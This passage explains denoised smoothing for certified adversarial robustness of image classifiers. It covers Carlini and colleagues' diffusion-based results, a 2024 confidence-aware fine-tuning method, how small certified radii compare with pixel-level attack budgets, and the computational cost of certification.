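The diffusion model greatly improved the results at small radii. Carlini and colleagues describe their method as better than all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but an earlier method was slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. Their system's clean accuracy fell as they added noise, from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 60.0% at σ = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned the classifiers on denoised images and achieved best certified accuracies of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 36.4% at 1.0.

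Carlini and colleagues think the method does worse at large radii because diffusion models invent details when an image is very noisy, and those details may belong to another class. Running the usual random denoising loop made this worse, so they denoise in a single step. A deterministic loop did better, raising one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image. The number of votes probably matters too. With 10,000 draws per ImageNet image, the largest radius they could certify at σ = 1.0 was about 3.2, so an image needed an almost unanimous vote to be certified at a radius of 3.0.

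*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) addresses the details that denoisers invent by fine-tuning the classifier only on denoised images that seem faithful to the original, using the classifier's confidence to choose them. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

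### Small radii and many votes

These radii are small if the attacker may change every pixel. Guaranteeing robustness to an L∞ budget requires a Euclidean radius of at least that budget times the square root of the number of pixel values. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that is about 1.74, and certified accuracy was down to 36.4% at a radius of 1.0. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, or changing a single value by up to 127 steps. The certified figures can't be compared directly with the 75.28% that adversarial training reaches on CIFAR-10, because the budgets differ and the 75.28% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, obtained from attacks.

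Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues' larger models took 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify one noisy copy, so 10,000 copies would take about four hours on one graphics card. A live system that only has to return a label can use fewer copies, but even 100 would take two and a half minutes.
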